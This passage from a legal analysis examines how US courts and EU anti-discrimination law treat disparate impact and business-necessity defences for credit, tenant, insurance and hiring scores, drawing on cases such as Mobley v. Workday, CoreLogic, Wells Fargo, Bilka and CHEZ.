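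A certificate would probably help a defendant most at the third step. If the claimant's expert proposes a ten-feature score with 285 defaults, the lender can ordinarily attack only that score, and the expert can then propose another. The lower bound lets the lender answer every ten-feature formula built from those features at once, because none would have had fewer than 281 defaults on the data. The judge would need the solver's settings and the prepared data, and the claimant's expert would need enough access to rerun the search with different cut-offs and other kinds of model.

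Whether the lender then wins depends on how much loss the law allows, as with any alternative. A lender takes a risk by offering such precise evidence, because a judge who applies HUD's 2013 rule may decide that 8 defaults in 5,460 loans is a minor loss to accept for a smaller disparity.

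## How defendants have answered in US cases about scoring systems

In nine prominent US disputes over scoring or screening software, no court has yet ruled on whether the system was necessary enough to justify its effect on a protected group. The decided cases therefore offer a lender little help in predicting whether a court would tolerate 8 extra defaults.

| Dispute | System | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
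| DeHoyos v. Allstate | Credit-based insurance score | Settled, 2007 |
| Ojo v. Farmers | Credit-based insurance score | Ended by state insurance law, 2011 |
| Louis v. SafeRent | Tenant score | Settled, 2024 |
| Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic | Criminal-record filter for tenants | Vendor won at the first step; appeal court agreed, February 2026 |
| Huskey v. State Farm | Program that flags insurance claims as possible fraud | Still gathering evidence, February 2026 |
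| Wells Fargo mortgage litigation | Credit scorecards and automated rules | Judge refused a class action, August 2025; individual claims remained |
| Oliver v. Navy Federal | Mortgage underwriting algorithm | Appeal court revived part of the class action, February 2026 |
| Massachusetts and Earnest | Student-loan underwriting model | Settled, July 2025 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Software that ranks job applicants | Judge refused an early appeal, July 2026 |

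### Insurance scores and the prediction of risk

American insurers use credit records to predict how often customers will make claims, and set premiums accordingly. In *DeHoyos v. Allstate* (2003), Black and Hispanic customers alleged that Allstate's scoring formula made them pay more than white customers. Allstate first argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 statute that stops general federal laws from overriding state insurance law, barred the discrimination claims. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument because Allstate had not shown that the claims would conflict with any state rule. Allstate then settled before any court tested whether the formula predicted insurance claims.

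Farmers won with the same argument. Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, said that his premium had risen by 9% although he had made no claims, and he blamed a credit score built on factors that Farmers did not disclose. The Ninth Circuit asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state law let insurers use race-neutral credit scores that have a racially disparate impact. The Texas court ruled in 2011 that it did, which ended the federal claim without Farmers having to justify its score.

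A 2007 FTC study of car insurance found that credit-based scores predicted claims. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. FTC staff tried to build a score that predicted claims as well with a smaller gap between racial and ethnic groups, but failed. Critics objected that insurers had supplied the data. Methods of searching for alternative scores were also much weaker in 2007 than they are now. Even so, a court could have learned more about necessity from the study than from the parties' arguments in the Allstate and Farmers appeals.

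Insurers have a harder time using the argument about risk to defend practices other than pricing. In *PCI v. HUD* (2024), a challenge to HUD's disparate-impact rule, Judge Pallmeyer accepted that insurers depend on classifying risks. But she noted that marketing, claims processing and payment do not involve actuarial decisions, and cited the State Farm case.

*Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* concerns a program that State Farm allegedly used to predict which home-insurance claims might be fraudulent. The original complaint cites a survey of about 800 white and Black homeowners. According to the plaintiffs, Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. One plaintiff also compared her treatment with that of a white neighbour insured by State Farm, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

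State Farm argued that state insurance law displaced the claims, that the Fair Housing Act did not apply, and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a disparate impact. In September 2023 the judge dismissed two of the three housing claims. She let the claim about discriminatory terms and services proceed because she found home insurance closely enough related to the sale of a home. She also found that the plaintiffs had adequately connected their statistics to State Farm's claims-processing algorithms, but left open whether the insurance-law argument might succeed later.

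State Farm has not yet had to justify the program. If the program learned from claims that employees chose to investigate, it would have the same flaw as a hiring score trained on recruiters' picks, and State Farm would need evidence about which claims were actually fraudulent.

### Vendors that say the customer decides

When a landlord or employer buys scores from a vendor, a rejected applicant may prefer to sue the vendor, which sells the same product to thousands of customers. Vendors usually answer that they supply information and that the customer makes the decision.

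Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in a building that required a score of 443 from SafeRent's software. She had a federal rent voucher and a reference showing that she had paid rent on time for many years, but she scored 324. She and another applicant sued in 2022. They alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which typically covers most of the rent. SafeRent argued that it did not make housing decisions. The judge let the fair-housing claims proceed in 2023, and SafeRent settled in 2024 while denying that it had broken the law.

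CoreLogic made the same argument and won. Its product, CrimSAFE, filters criminal records and does not calculate a score. The landlord chooses which types of offence count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how many years to look back. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, to move in with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him in 2016 because CrimSAFE had found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which prosecutors later withdrew. Arroyo argued that such screening disproportionately excludes Hispanic applicants.

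After a ten-day trial, a federal judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The Justice Department supported the plaintiff, Arroyo, on appeal in 2023 in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. It said the judge was wrong to hold that a vendor must control the landlord's final decision to be liable, according to MLex's *Federal judge erred in saying CoreLogic algorithm not responsible for housing discrimination* (2023).

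In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with the Department that the Act excludes no type of defendant. But it ruled for CoreLogic because Arroyo had not shown that CoreLogic directly caused the rejection. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, housing liability generally stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. After CoreLogic supplied the tool, WinnResidential itself chose the settings, decided which employees could see the full record, and rejected the application.

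Arroyo also argued the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased adviser's influence counts when the decision-maker merely passes on the adviser's view. The judges replied that the screening policy came from WinnResidential, and that CoreLogic had told landlords to check whether the records applied.

When Arroyo complained to a state agency, WinnResidential said that it did not know the facts behind the criminal background findings and that it trusted CoreLogic's reports. It then let Mikhail move in and settled. CoreLogic left the decision to WinnResidential while WinnResidential relied on CoreLogic, and neither had to explain why a shoplifting charge without a conviction makes someone a bad tenant.

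The Second Circuit also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had sued alongside Arroyo, lacked standing, the concrete injury a party needs in order to sue. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and teaching people about criminal-record screening. The judges relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a defendant. The ruling matters for other cases because an organisation can see patterns that a single rejected tenant cannot.

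### Workday and its customers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruiting software and received no offers. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Other applicants have since joined his lawsuit, alleging that the software disadvantages people because of race, age, sex or disability.

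Workday says its software does not make hiring decisions and considers only job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the employer's traditional job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria.

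CrimSAFE is much closer to a spreadsheet that filters by its user's criteria, since each landlord chose what it would search for. A machine-learned score is closer to Workday's alleged product, because the vendor usually picks the features and the training data. The Second Circuit's decision may therefore protect fewer vendors than it seems to. That decision also followed a trial, whereas Judge Lin had to assume that the applicants' allegations were true. Workday could still win by proving that its customers treat its rankings as one piece of information among many.

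In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue together. Workday had said that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight individual employers gave its recommendations. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let applicants bring disparate-impact claims. It cited two appeal courts, according to HR Dive, but Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026.

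On 22 June Lin also let the applicants use California law, although some live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Their complaint now said that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that a company acting for an employer is directly liable in California for its own part in hiring, so the applicants do not first have to prove a customer liable. Lin let the applicants pursue a claim that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed one applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicant had not asked permission to add it.

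On 6 July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The applicants now have to prove what the software does. A trial of the age claims would reveal little about business necessity, because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The race claims under Title VII would test the defence properly. Title VII requires a practice to be job-related "for the position in question", and Workday's customers fill thousands of different positions. No court has decided whether Workday would have to validate its rankings for each kind of job, or whether its customers would have to supply that evidence.

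### Human review and the missing practice

Mortgage lenders make their own lending decisions, so they cannot argue that a customer is responsible for them. They have instead argued that employees review the software's output, and that applicants have not identified the practice that caused the gap between groups.

In 2020 Wells Fargo approved 47% of refinancing applications from Black homeowners and 72% from white homeowners, an impact ratio of about 0.65. Wells Fargo said legitimate credit-related factors explained the difference. Black and Hispanic applicants sued over what they called its "CORE/ECS" system and asked to represent a class of at least 119,100 people.

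CORE is software that guides a loan application through the process. A separate program, the Risk Engine, sorted applications into risk classes using up to 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes. ECS, the Enhanced Credit Score, is a pair of scorecards. Wells Fargo said that they fit on two or three sheets of paper and that anyone could calculate them by hand. Human underwriters made the final decision.

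In *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2025), the applicants' expert found that a significant gap in approvals remained after she controlled for the main underwriting factors. Wells Fargo's expert largely accepted the calculation but said that someone would have to read a sample of the files to tell whether the rejections were wrong. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to certify the class, saying that the applicants had shown a disparity but had no evidence connecting it to the system they were challenging.

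Judge Donato relied on *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over decisions by individual managers. A class needs a common answer to why each member lost out. *Watson* lets claimants challenge discretionary decisions, but they have trouble doing so as a class, and few people can afford a statistical expert for a claim over one lost mortgage. Human review therefore helps a defendant more than *Watson* alone would suggest.

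The applicants' class definition also made it hard to blame the score, because most of the proposed groups consisted of people whom either ECS or an outside system had approved and Wells Fargo's underwriters had then rejected. The applicants might have done better to challenge three ECS features that, they said, Wells Fargo itself had identified as possible proxies for race: serious past delinquencies, average age of accounts and recent credit inquiries. An expert with the scorecard and the data could have removed these features, rescored everybody and counted the changes. Donato said that the applicants had to provide that kind of proof.

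The plaintiffs' lawyer called the denial of class certification procedural, according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*. This is fair because Judge Donato did not decide whether the scorecards were justified, and he left the individual claims for summary judgment or trial. Wells Fargo did not dispute that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, but a lender in its position almost certainly would after the CFPB's 2026 rule.

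The claimants did better against Navy Federal, the largest US credit union. A CNN analysis without access to credit scores found that in 2022 Navy Federal approved more than 75% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and fewer than 50% of Black applicants. Navy Federal argued that applicants for different loans in different states could not form a class. The Fourth Circuit agreed about a class seeking damages, but said the trial court had ruled out a class seeking a court order to change the process too early (opinion attached to the Supreme Court filing by Navy Federal Credit Union, 2026).

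The lower court's judges reasoned that if Navy Federal used a single algorithm for everyone, one answer could settle whether it caused the disparity, and one answer could settle whether some interest of Navy Federal's justified using it. Pleading business necessity could therefore help claimants sue together, because a defendant that says its score is necessary usually means necessary for all applicants. Navy Federal might still show that it uses different processes for different loans. The Supreme Court gave it until 9 June 2026 to ask for review, according to the docket in *Navy Federal Credit Union v. Laquita Oliver* (2026).

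Nobody has won any of the nine disputes by arguing that a score is an industry standard. HUD proposed a defence of that kind in 2019 and then dropped it. The Wells Fargo applicants used the argument against the bank, since some of them had passed the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages. A lender that rejects people who meet the industry's standard has to explain what its own process adds.

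### Trade secrets and privileged tests

Companies often refuse to describe a scoring formula because competitors could copy it. US law does not give trade secrets absolute protection in a lawsuit, so a judge can order a company to hand over a formula and limit who sees it, often to the other side's lawyers and experts. None of the nine claims has failed outright because of secrecy, and secrecy can help claimants early in a case. The applicants suing Navy Federal could not name the variables or weights in its algorithm, but the Fourth Circuit let their case continue and cited decisions that had allowed claimants to gather evidence when the defendant held the facts.

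Secrecy still causes delay. The judge in the State Farm case limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the tools that separate possibly fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to make it hand over what the homeowners had requested, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. More than three years after the first complaint, the parties were still gathering evidence.

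Legal privilege may be a bigger obstacle. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The Mobley applicants asked for the test data, but a magistrate judge denied the request on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that mentioning the tests in a company fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

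Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies run their bias tests through lawyers so that the results can be privileged. But a company can't normally withhold privileged results and also rely on them in court, so an employer that wants credit for its testing under California's rules will probably have to disclose what it found. An employer that keeps its tests privileged will need other evidence that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

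The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. But some of the customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. Without those records, the applicants cannot easily measure selection rates, and unless they show a disparity, Workday does not have to prove business necessity. The judge did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports and federal contractor documents, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

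### What settlements require

Allstate settled, agreeing to adopt a new formula, publish it, and pay eligible customers between $50 and $150. Publishing the formula was an unusual concession from an insurer and let outsiders check it. The settlement did not establish whether the old or the new formula was necessary.

SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, not to provide a score for applicants with rent vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score for them. A score could predict missed rent reasonably well among all tenants but poorly among voucher holders. If a public agency pays 70% of their rent, for example, their credit history may predict very little. SafeRent would therefore need to compare scores with tenancy outcomes among voucher holders. It can also comply by giving no score, which leaves landlords to judge these applicants by their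 own methods.

Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million without a trial. The state attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the cohort default rate, the share of a school's former students who default on federal loans. Students at schools with many Black and Hispanic students were more likely to lose points because of other people's defaults. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them partly on its underwriters' arbitrary decisions. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to written policies, regular fair-lending tests and controls over its models.

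A school's default rate may well help predict whether a graduate repays. The state could have argued that a lender could use the graduate's own income and debts instead, and Earnest could have responded by showing how many more defaults that would cause. The settlement did not resolve that dispute, so other lenders cannot tell from it whether using such a feature is unlawful or only expensive to defend.

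Companies have good reason to settle before a judge examines their models. A ruling could expose every customer or competitor using a similar score to legal claims, while a settlement binds only the parties. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, guesses that Workday is trying to narrow the issues so it can settle before the case makes law that would harm its business. These nine disputes also all attracted publicity, so they aren't evidence of how often scores survive less publicized challenges.

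Disparate-impact cases can still reach judgment. Four New York homeowners won damages from Emigrant, a lender whose refinancing loans charged 18% interest after a missed payment. On 12 January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review reverse-redlining lawsuit* (2026). But the dispute was about loan terms and did not require a court to decide how well a score predicted anything.

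### A promotion test that a court did examine

In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the First Circuit reviewed a challenge by Black and Hispanic police officers to the written tests that Boston and other Massachusetts cities used to choose sergeants. Boston promoted officers in order of their scores, which combined a multiple-choice test with points for education and experience. The trial judge found that Boston's process had a disparate impact, so the city had to justify it.

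Boston relied on content validity. Its expert, an industrial psychologist, traced the questions to studies of what sergeants do and need to know. In his opinion, the test combined with the points for education and experience was "minimally valid". The officers' lawyers objected that a written test missed important abilities such as leadership. The trial judge nevertheless found that candidates who scored higher were likely to perform better as sergeants, and the First Circuit upheld that finding by two votes to one.

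The officers also had to show an alternative, and they suggested adding interviews, role-playing exercises or performance reviews. Boston had tried a broader process in 2002, at a cost of more than $1 million. The appeal judges accepted that such methods could be valid, but found too little evidence that using them would have increased the number of Black and Hispanic officers promoted in the years at issue.

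The case reached this stage partly because Boston could not use most of the arguments that have delayed the software cases. It chose the test, ranked officers by their scores and promoted them in that order. The officers knew what the test contained and could compare scores by race. No vendor or underwriter was involved between the score and the decision, so the trial could focus on whether the test was good enough.

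A defendant could win a similar trial about a machine-learned score if the score need only be "minimally valid" and the claimant cannot prove that an alternative would have reduced the disparity. But validating a test does not guarantee a win. In 2022 a Massachusetts judge considered promotion tests from the same series under state law and ruled against the state agency that wrote them. The state later agreed to pay $40 million.

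## How EU law tests the justification for indirect discrimination

US claimants have rarely got far enough to make a scoring company prove necessity. EU law puts a lighter burden on the claimant and a heavier one on the score's user, who must show that it needs the score and that no less harmful method would work.

Most EU discrimination law takes the form of directives, which require member states to write certain rules into their national law. A rejected applicant sues in a national court under that national law. If the directive's meaning is unclear, the national court can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court of Justice interprets the directive and sends the case back, so it often explains the test for justification without deciding whether the defendant has passed it.

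### What the directives cover

Four directives define indirect discrimination in almost the same words. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) is typical: a neutral criterion that would put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the defendant can objectively justify it. The directives differ in the traits they protect and the sectors they cover:

| Directive | Protected traits | Where it applies |
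|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services, housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, including insurance, but not education or advertising |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, pay and occupational pensions |

A lender in the EU must therefore be able to justify a score that disadvantages women or an ethnic minority. No directive in the table covers a loan score that disadvantages people over 60, although some national laws do. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection for the traits in Directive 2000/78 to goods and services, but the proposal stalled because it needs the agreement of all the member states.

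Directive 2000/43 also leaves out differences of treatment based on nationality, and the Court of Justice has read "ethnic origin" narrowly in a lending case. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car-loan company asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and EFTA. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and that a rule affecting everyone born outside the region did not put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage. A lender whose score uses place of birth could cite this decision, but it would carry less weight if the claimant could show that the score mostly rejected people from one ethnic group.

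### How large the disadvantage must be

EU law has no four-fifths rule. The leading case on statistics concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reported that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify in 1985. Women's qualifying rate was 89% of men's, but women were about 1.4 times as likely as men not to qualify.

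The Court of Justice recommended comparing the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the rule. It said the 1985 figures did not appear to show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women qualified, but a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period. The House of Lords then split over whether the gap between 1985 and 1991 met that description. The invented lender's rates of 60% and 42% should easily be enough.

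Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found no consistent threshold. They suggest comparing a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. At the lender, group B makes up 38% of those rejected and 23% of those accepted. If income is a legitimate reason for the difference, repeating the comparison among people with similar incomes shows how much of the gap remains.

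### Direct discrimination and inseparable features

Direct discrimination, which means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected trait, generally cannot be objectively justified. Directive 2000/43 allows only narrow exceptions, such as for traits that a job genuinely requires and for measures that compensate for past disadvantage. Directive 2000/78, however, lets member states accept justifications for direct age discrimination.

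Whether a feature counts as direct discrimination can therefore decide a case. A Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant applicant, Elisabeth Dekker, because its insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefits during maternity leave. In *Dekker* (1990) the Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the employer's financial loss did not justify it. A résumé model with a feature for past maternity leave would raise the same problem. Men also work part-time, however, so a rule about part-timers is normally indirect discrimination.

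The line between direct and indirect discrimination became less clear in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had put every meter in the district on pylons six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, but put meters in other districts at 1.7 metres. Nikolova, who was not Roma, thought her bills were too high and could not check them.

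CHEZ said the practice was meant to prevent tampering and illegal connections. The Court of Justice held that it was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had determined the decision to adopt it, even if there were other reasons. National judges could take into account that CHEZ used the practice only in Roma districts and had said in other cases that Roma customers were mainly responsible for the tampering. For indirect discrimination, the Court required a criterion "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic".

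That formula is hard to apply to a few hundred features that together reveal a person's ethnic origin, because no single feature is equivalent to the trait, though the combination may be close to it. McCrudden's *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ* examines whether the Court redrew the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination.

### Test-Achats and accurate statistics about sex

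Insurers' records show that women live longer on average and that young men have more car accidents. Directive 2004/113 banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states opt out if "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium opted out for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged its law.

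In *Case C-236/09* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the opt-out because it had no end date and so could let insurers depart from equal treatment indefinitely. The Court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adjust. It did not find their statistics wrong, but its ruling means that accurate prediction cannot justify a price that depends on the customer's sex.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to keep using features that correlate with sex if those features are true risk factors in their own right. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, although more men than women drive powerful cars, but it may not charge by the driver's height or weight. An insurer could check a doubtful feature by adding sex to a test model, as Fagan proposes for finding proxies.

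### Who has to prove what

Under the directives, claimants must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was no breach. National rules may allow claimants to establish those facts by any means, including statistics. The criterion need only be one that "would" put a group at a disadvantage.

The Court of Justice developed this shift in equal pay cases before the four directives existed. In *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), the Danish manufacturer Danfoss added individual supplements to basic pay for things like mobility, training and seniority. A union showed that women in two pay grades earned less on average than men in the same grades. No woman could tell which supplement explained the difference between her pay and a male colleague's.

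In Danfoss, the Court of Justice held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise workers would have no effective way to enforce equal pay. Applicants rejected by an opaque score are in a similar position, and a court could extend the reasoning to them. But the union in Danfoss had pay figures by sex, whereas a rejected borrower does not normally know the lender's approval rates by ethnic group, and the lender may not have recorded them.

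General statistics can partly make up for missing specific data. The European Commission's *Equal Pay* (2019) describes *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), in which an Austrian university employee challenged different limits on fixed-term contracts for part-time and full-time staff. She had no figures for university workers, so the Court let her use figures on part-time work in the whole Austrian labour market. By analogy, a borrower could use national data showing that her ethnic group has shorter credit histories, if she knows that the score uses length of credit history.

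An employer with a more transparent system is better protected. In *Royal Copenhagen* (1995), a case about piece-work pay, the Court held that a gap in average earnings did not by itself prove discrimination, because differences in individual output could explain it. But the employer might have to explain the gap if nobody could identify what had determined the rates.

The Court also treated each of Danfoss's criteria separately. Danfoss could reward training, or adaptability to different hours and places, if this was important for the worker's specific tasks. It did not have to justify rewarding length of service, because experience generally helps people to do their jobs better. In *Cadman* (2006) the Court added that an employer must justify using length of service if the worker produces evidence raising serious doubts about whether it is appropriate for a particular job.

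The Court treated quality of work differently because it considered it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse. If supplements for quality systematically went to men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion and could not justify its use. That reasoning would also undermine the justification for a hiring model that learned from supervisors' ratings and consistently scores women lower for quality.

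### A real need, with evidence

The three-part test for justification comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986). The German department store Bilka largely excluded part-time workers, most of whom were women, from its company pension. According to the *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1985), written to advise the Court, Bilka argued that it preferred full-time staff because late-afternoon and Saturday hours were hard to fill. The British government, which had joined the case, argued that judges should not second-guess an employer's business policy.

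The Court of Justice held that an employer could pursue a policy of employing as few part-timers as possible if this met "a real need". Excluding part-timers from the pension also had to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. The German court would therefore have to ask whether the store really had trouble staffing hours such as Saturdays, whether a worse pension for part-timers would help, and whether a less harmful measure, such as higher Saturday pay, would have worked.

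The Court of Justice held that Bilka did not have to design its pension scheme around the difficulties of workers with family responsibilities. A lender could cite this part of the ruling to argue that it need not make up for a group's poorer schools or lower wages. It would still have to show that it needed to use a score under which those disadvantages lead to rejections.

The defendant also needs evidence that its policy works. In the British unfair-dismissal case, the government said that the two-year rule encouraged recruitment by reducing employers' risk of being sued. *The Court of Justice clarifies the concept of indirect discrimination* (1999), a press release, reports the Court's answer that "mere generalisations" to that effect did not amount to objective justification. A lender who told a court only that people with short credit histories are riskier would probably fail for the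 same reason, and would need the kind of validation evidence discussed earlier.

The British government nevertheless won in the House of Lords, which accepted that it could reasonably have believed in its policy. Governments get this leeway when they make social policy, but private employers get less. In *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005), the English Court of Appeal, applying the EU test, held that the tribunal must judge for itself whether the practice is justified, not just whether a reasonable employer might have chosen it. The US Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion would defer to employers far more.

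### Why cost alone is not enough

In *Roks* (1994), a dispute over Dutch disability benefits, the Court of Justice held that budget concerns cannot justify sex discrimination by themselves. Otherwise the right to equal treatment would vary from place to place and year to year with the state of public finances. The Court applied a similar rule to employers in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998). Two Irish civil servants dropped to a lower point on the pay scale when they returned to full-time work after job-sharing, and most job-sharers were women. The Court held that the employer could not justify this solely because avoiding it would cost more.

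The Court also rejected German companies' worries about international competition as a justification. It ruled in *Deutsche Telekom AG v Vick and Another* (2000), a case about part-timers' pensions, that the social purpose of equal pay came before its economic purpose.

Lenders may find this rule hard to apply, since a private business usually measures its needs in money. A lender would say that rejecting applicants because they may not repay is different from refusing to treat people equally because that costs more. That distinction seems sound for the decision to score applicants at all, but less convincing if the lender has found a fairer score and keeps the old one only to avoid the expense of switching.

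Even a genuine economic reason may justify only part of a disparity. In *Enderby* (1993), a British health authority paid speech therapists, nearly all of them women, less than pharmacists. It said it had to pay pharmacists more to attract enough of them. The Court held that if market forces explained only part of the difference, they justified only that part. A court could apply the same idea to a score by asking how much of the gap between groups the lender's stated need explains. Plecko and Bareinboim ask a similar question about how much disparity the threshold adds to differences in real outcomes.

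### Strict necessity and the final weighing

The Court of Justice went through every step of the test in its electricity-meter judgment. It first said that courts must interpret objective justification strictly where ethnic origin is involved. It accepted that preventing fraud, protecting lives and securing the electricity supply were legitimate aims. But the electricity company, CHEZ, had to prove that the tampering had happened, how much of it there had been, and why a major risk remained years later. CHEZ had withdrawn its requests for an expert report and witnesses, and it could not simply call the problem "common knowledge".

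Putting meters out of reach seemed an appropriate way to stop tampering, so the next question was whether a less harmful measure would have worked. Other electricity companies had moved their meters back to normal height and used different techniques, and newspapers had described meters that let companies detect tampering remotely. The Court told the Bulgarian judges that the practice was not necessary if such measures could achieve the company's aims.

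The Court added that if no alternative was as effective, the national court would have to decide whether the harm was out of proportion to the aim. The national court had to consider that the practice was offensive, that it prevented residents from monitoring their consumption, and that it applied to everyone in the district although most had done nothing wrong. The Court thought the practice would probably fail this test. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled.

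This final weighing has no equivalent in the usual US steps. It matters for scores because they also rate people by what others like them have done. A lender that gives everyone in a district a lower score because many residents have defaulted reasons much as CHEZ did. The analogy is weaker for a score based on the applicant's own missed payments.

### The lender under the EU test

If the lender's groups A and B are ethnic groups, its selection rates would raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, provided the claimant could obtain them. Getting repaid is almost certainly a legitimate aim, and EU consumer credit law requires lenders to assess whether borrowers can repay. The lender's experiment with rejected applicants showed that the score is suited to that aim overall, but the lender would still have to explain why it rejected people from group B who were no riskier than some it accepted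 from group A.

The biggest difference from the US comes at the next step:

| Issue | US employment law (Title VII) | EU directives |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the practice | Employer must prove it | Defendant must prove it; cost alone is not enough |
| Less harmful alternative | Claimant must prove that one exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it | Defendant must prove that the practice is necessary, so that no less harmful means would do |
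| If no alternative is as effective | Employer wins | Court may still find the harm excessive |

One of the ten-feature scores in the earlier example matched the full model's defaults with a smaller disparity. A US claimant would have to find that score. In the EU, its existence would mean the full model was not necessary, and the lender would bear the risk of not having looked for it.

No lender can test every possible model, and a national court is unlikely to demand it. In the Bulgarian case the alternatives came from the equality commission and the press, so claimants still have good reason to suggest their own. A lender would probably need to answer those suggestions and show that it had searched seriously itself. An optimality certificate that includes a limit on disparity would be more useful in an EU court than in a US one, because it helps to prove that no better score exists, at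 least among formulas of one kind.

The alternative that gave 210 more loans to group B is harder to assess, because it also caused six more defaults and cut profit by about half a percent. The lender could argue that this score is less effective than its own, so it is not evidence that the current one is unnecessary. An EU court would still have to consider whether the current score's harm to group B was excessive for such a small gain. It should also consider the reliable borrowers from group A who would lose their loans under the alternative.

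The Court of Justice has not set a percentage of accuracy that a business must be willing to lose. The practice in the electricity case stigmatised a whole district, and judges may see a single rejected loan as a lesser harm. The result for this lender is hard to predict, but its position is weaker than it would be under Title VII, and much weaker than that of US lenders under the CFPB's 2026 rule.

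### Whether predictive accuracy is a legitimate aim

Legal scholars disagree about how far accuracy alone should justify a score. In *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Philipp Hacker argued that companies will often be able to justify an accurate model when the groups actually differ in the outcome. He thought claimants would have a stronger case where biased training data had distorted the predictions. Because he expected discrimination law to leave large gaps, he proposed also using data protection law to open companies' models to scrutiny.

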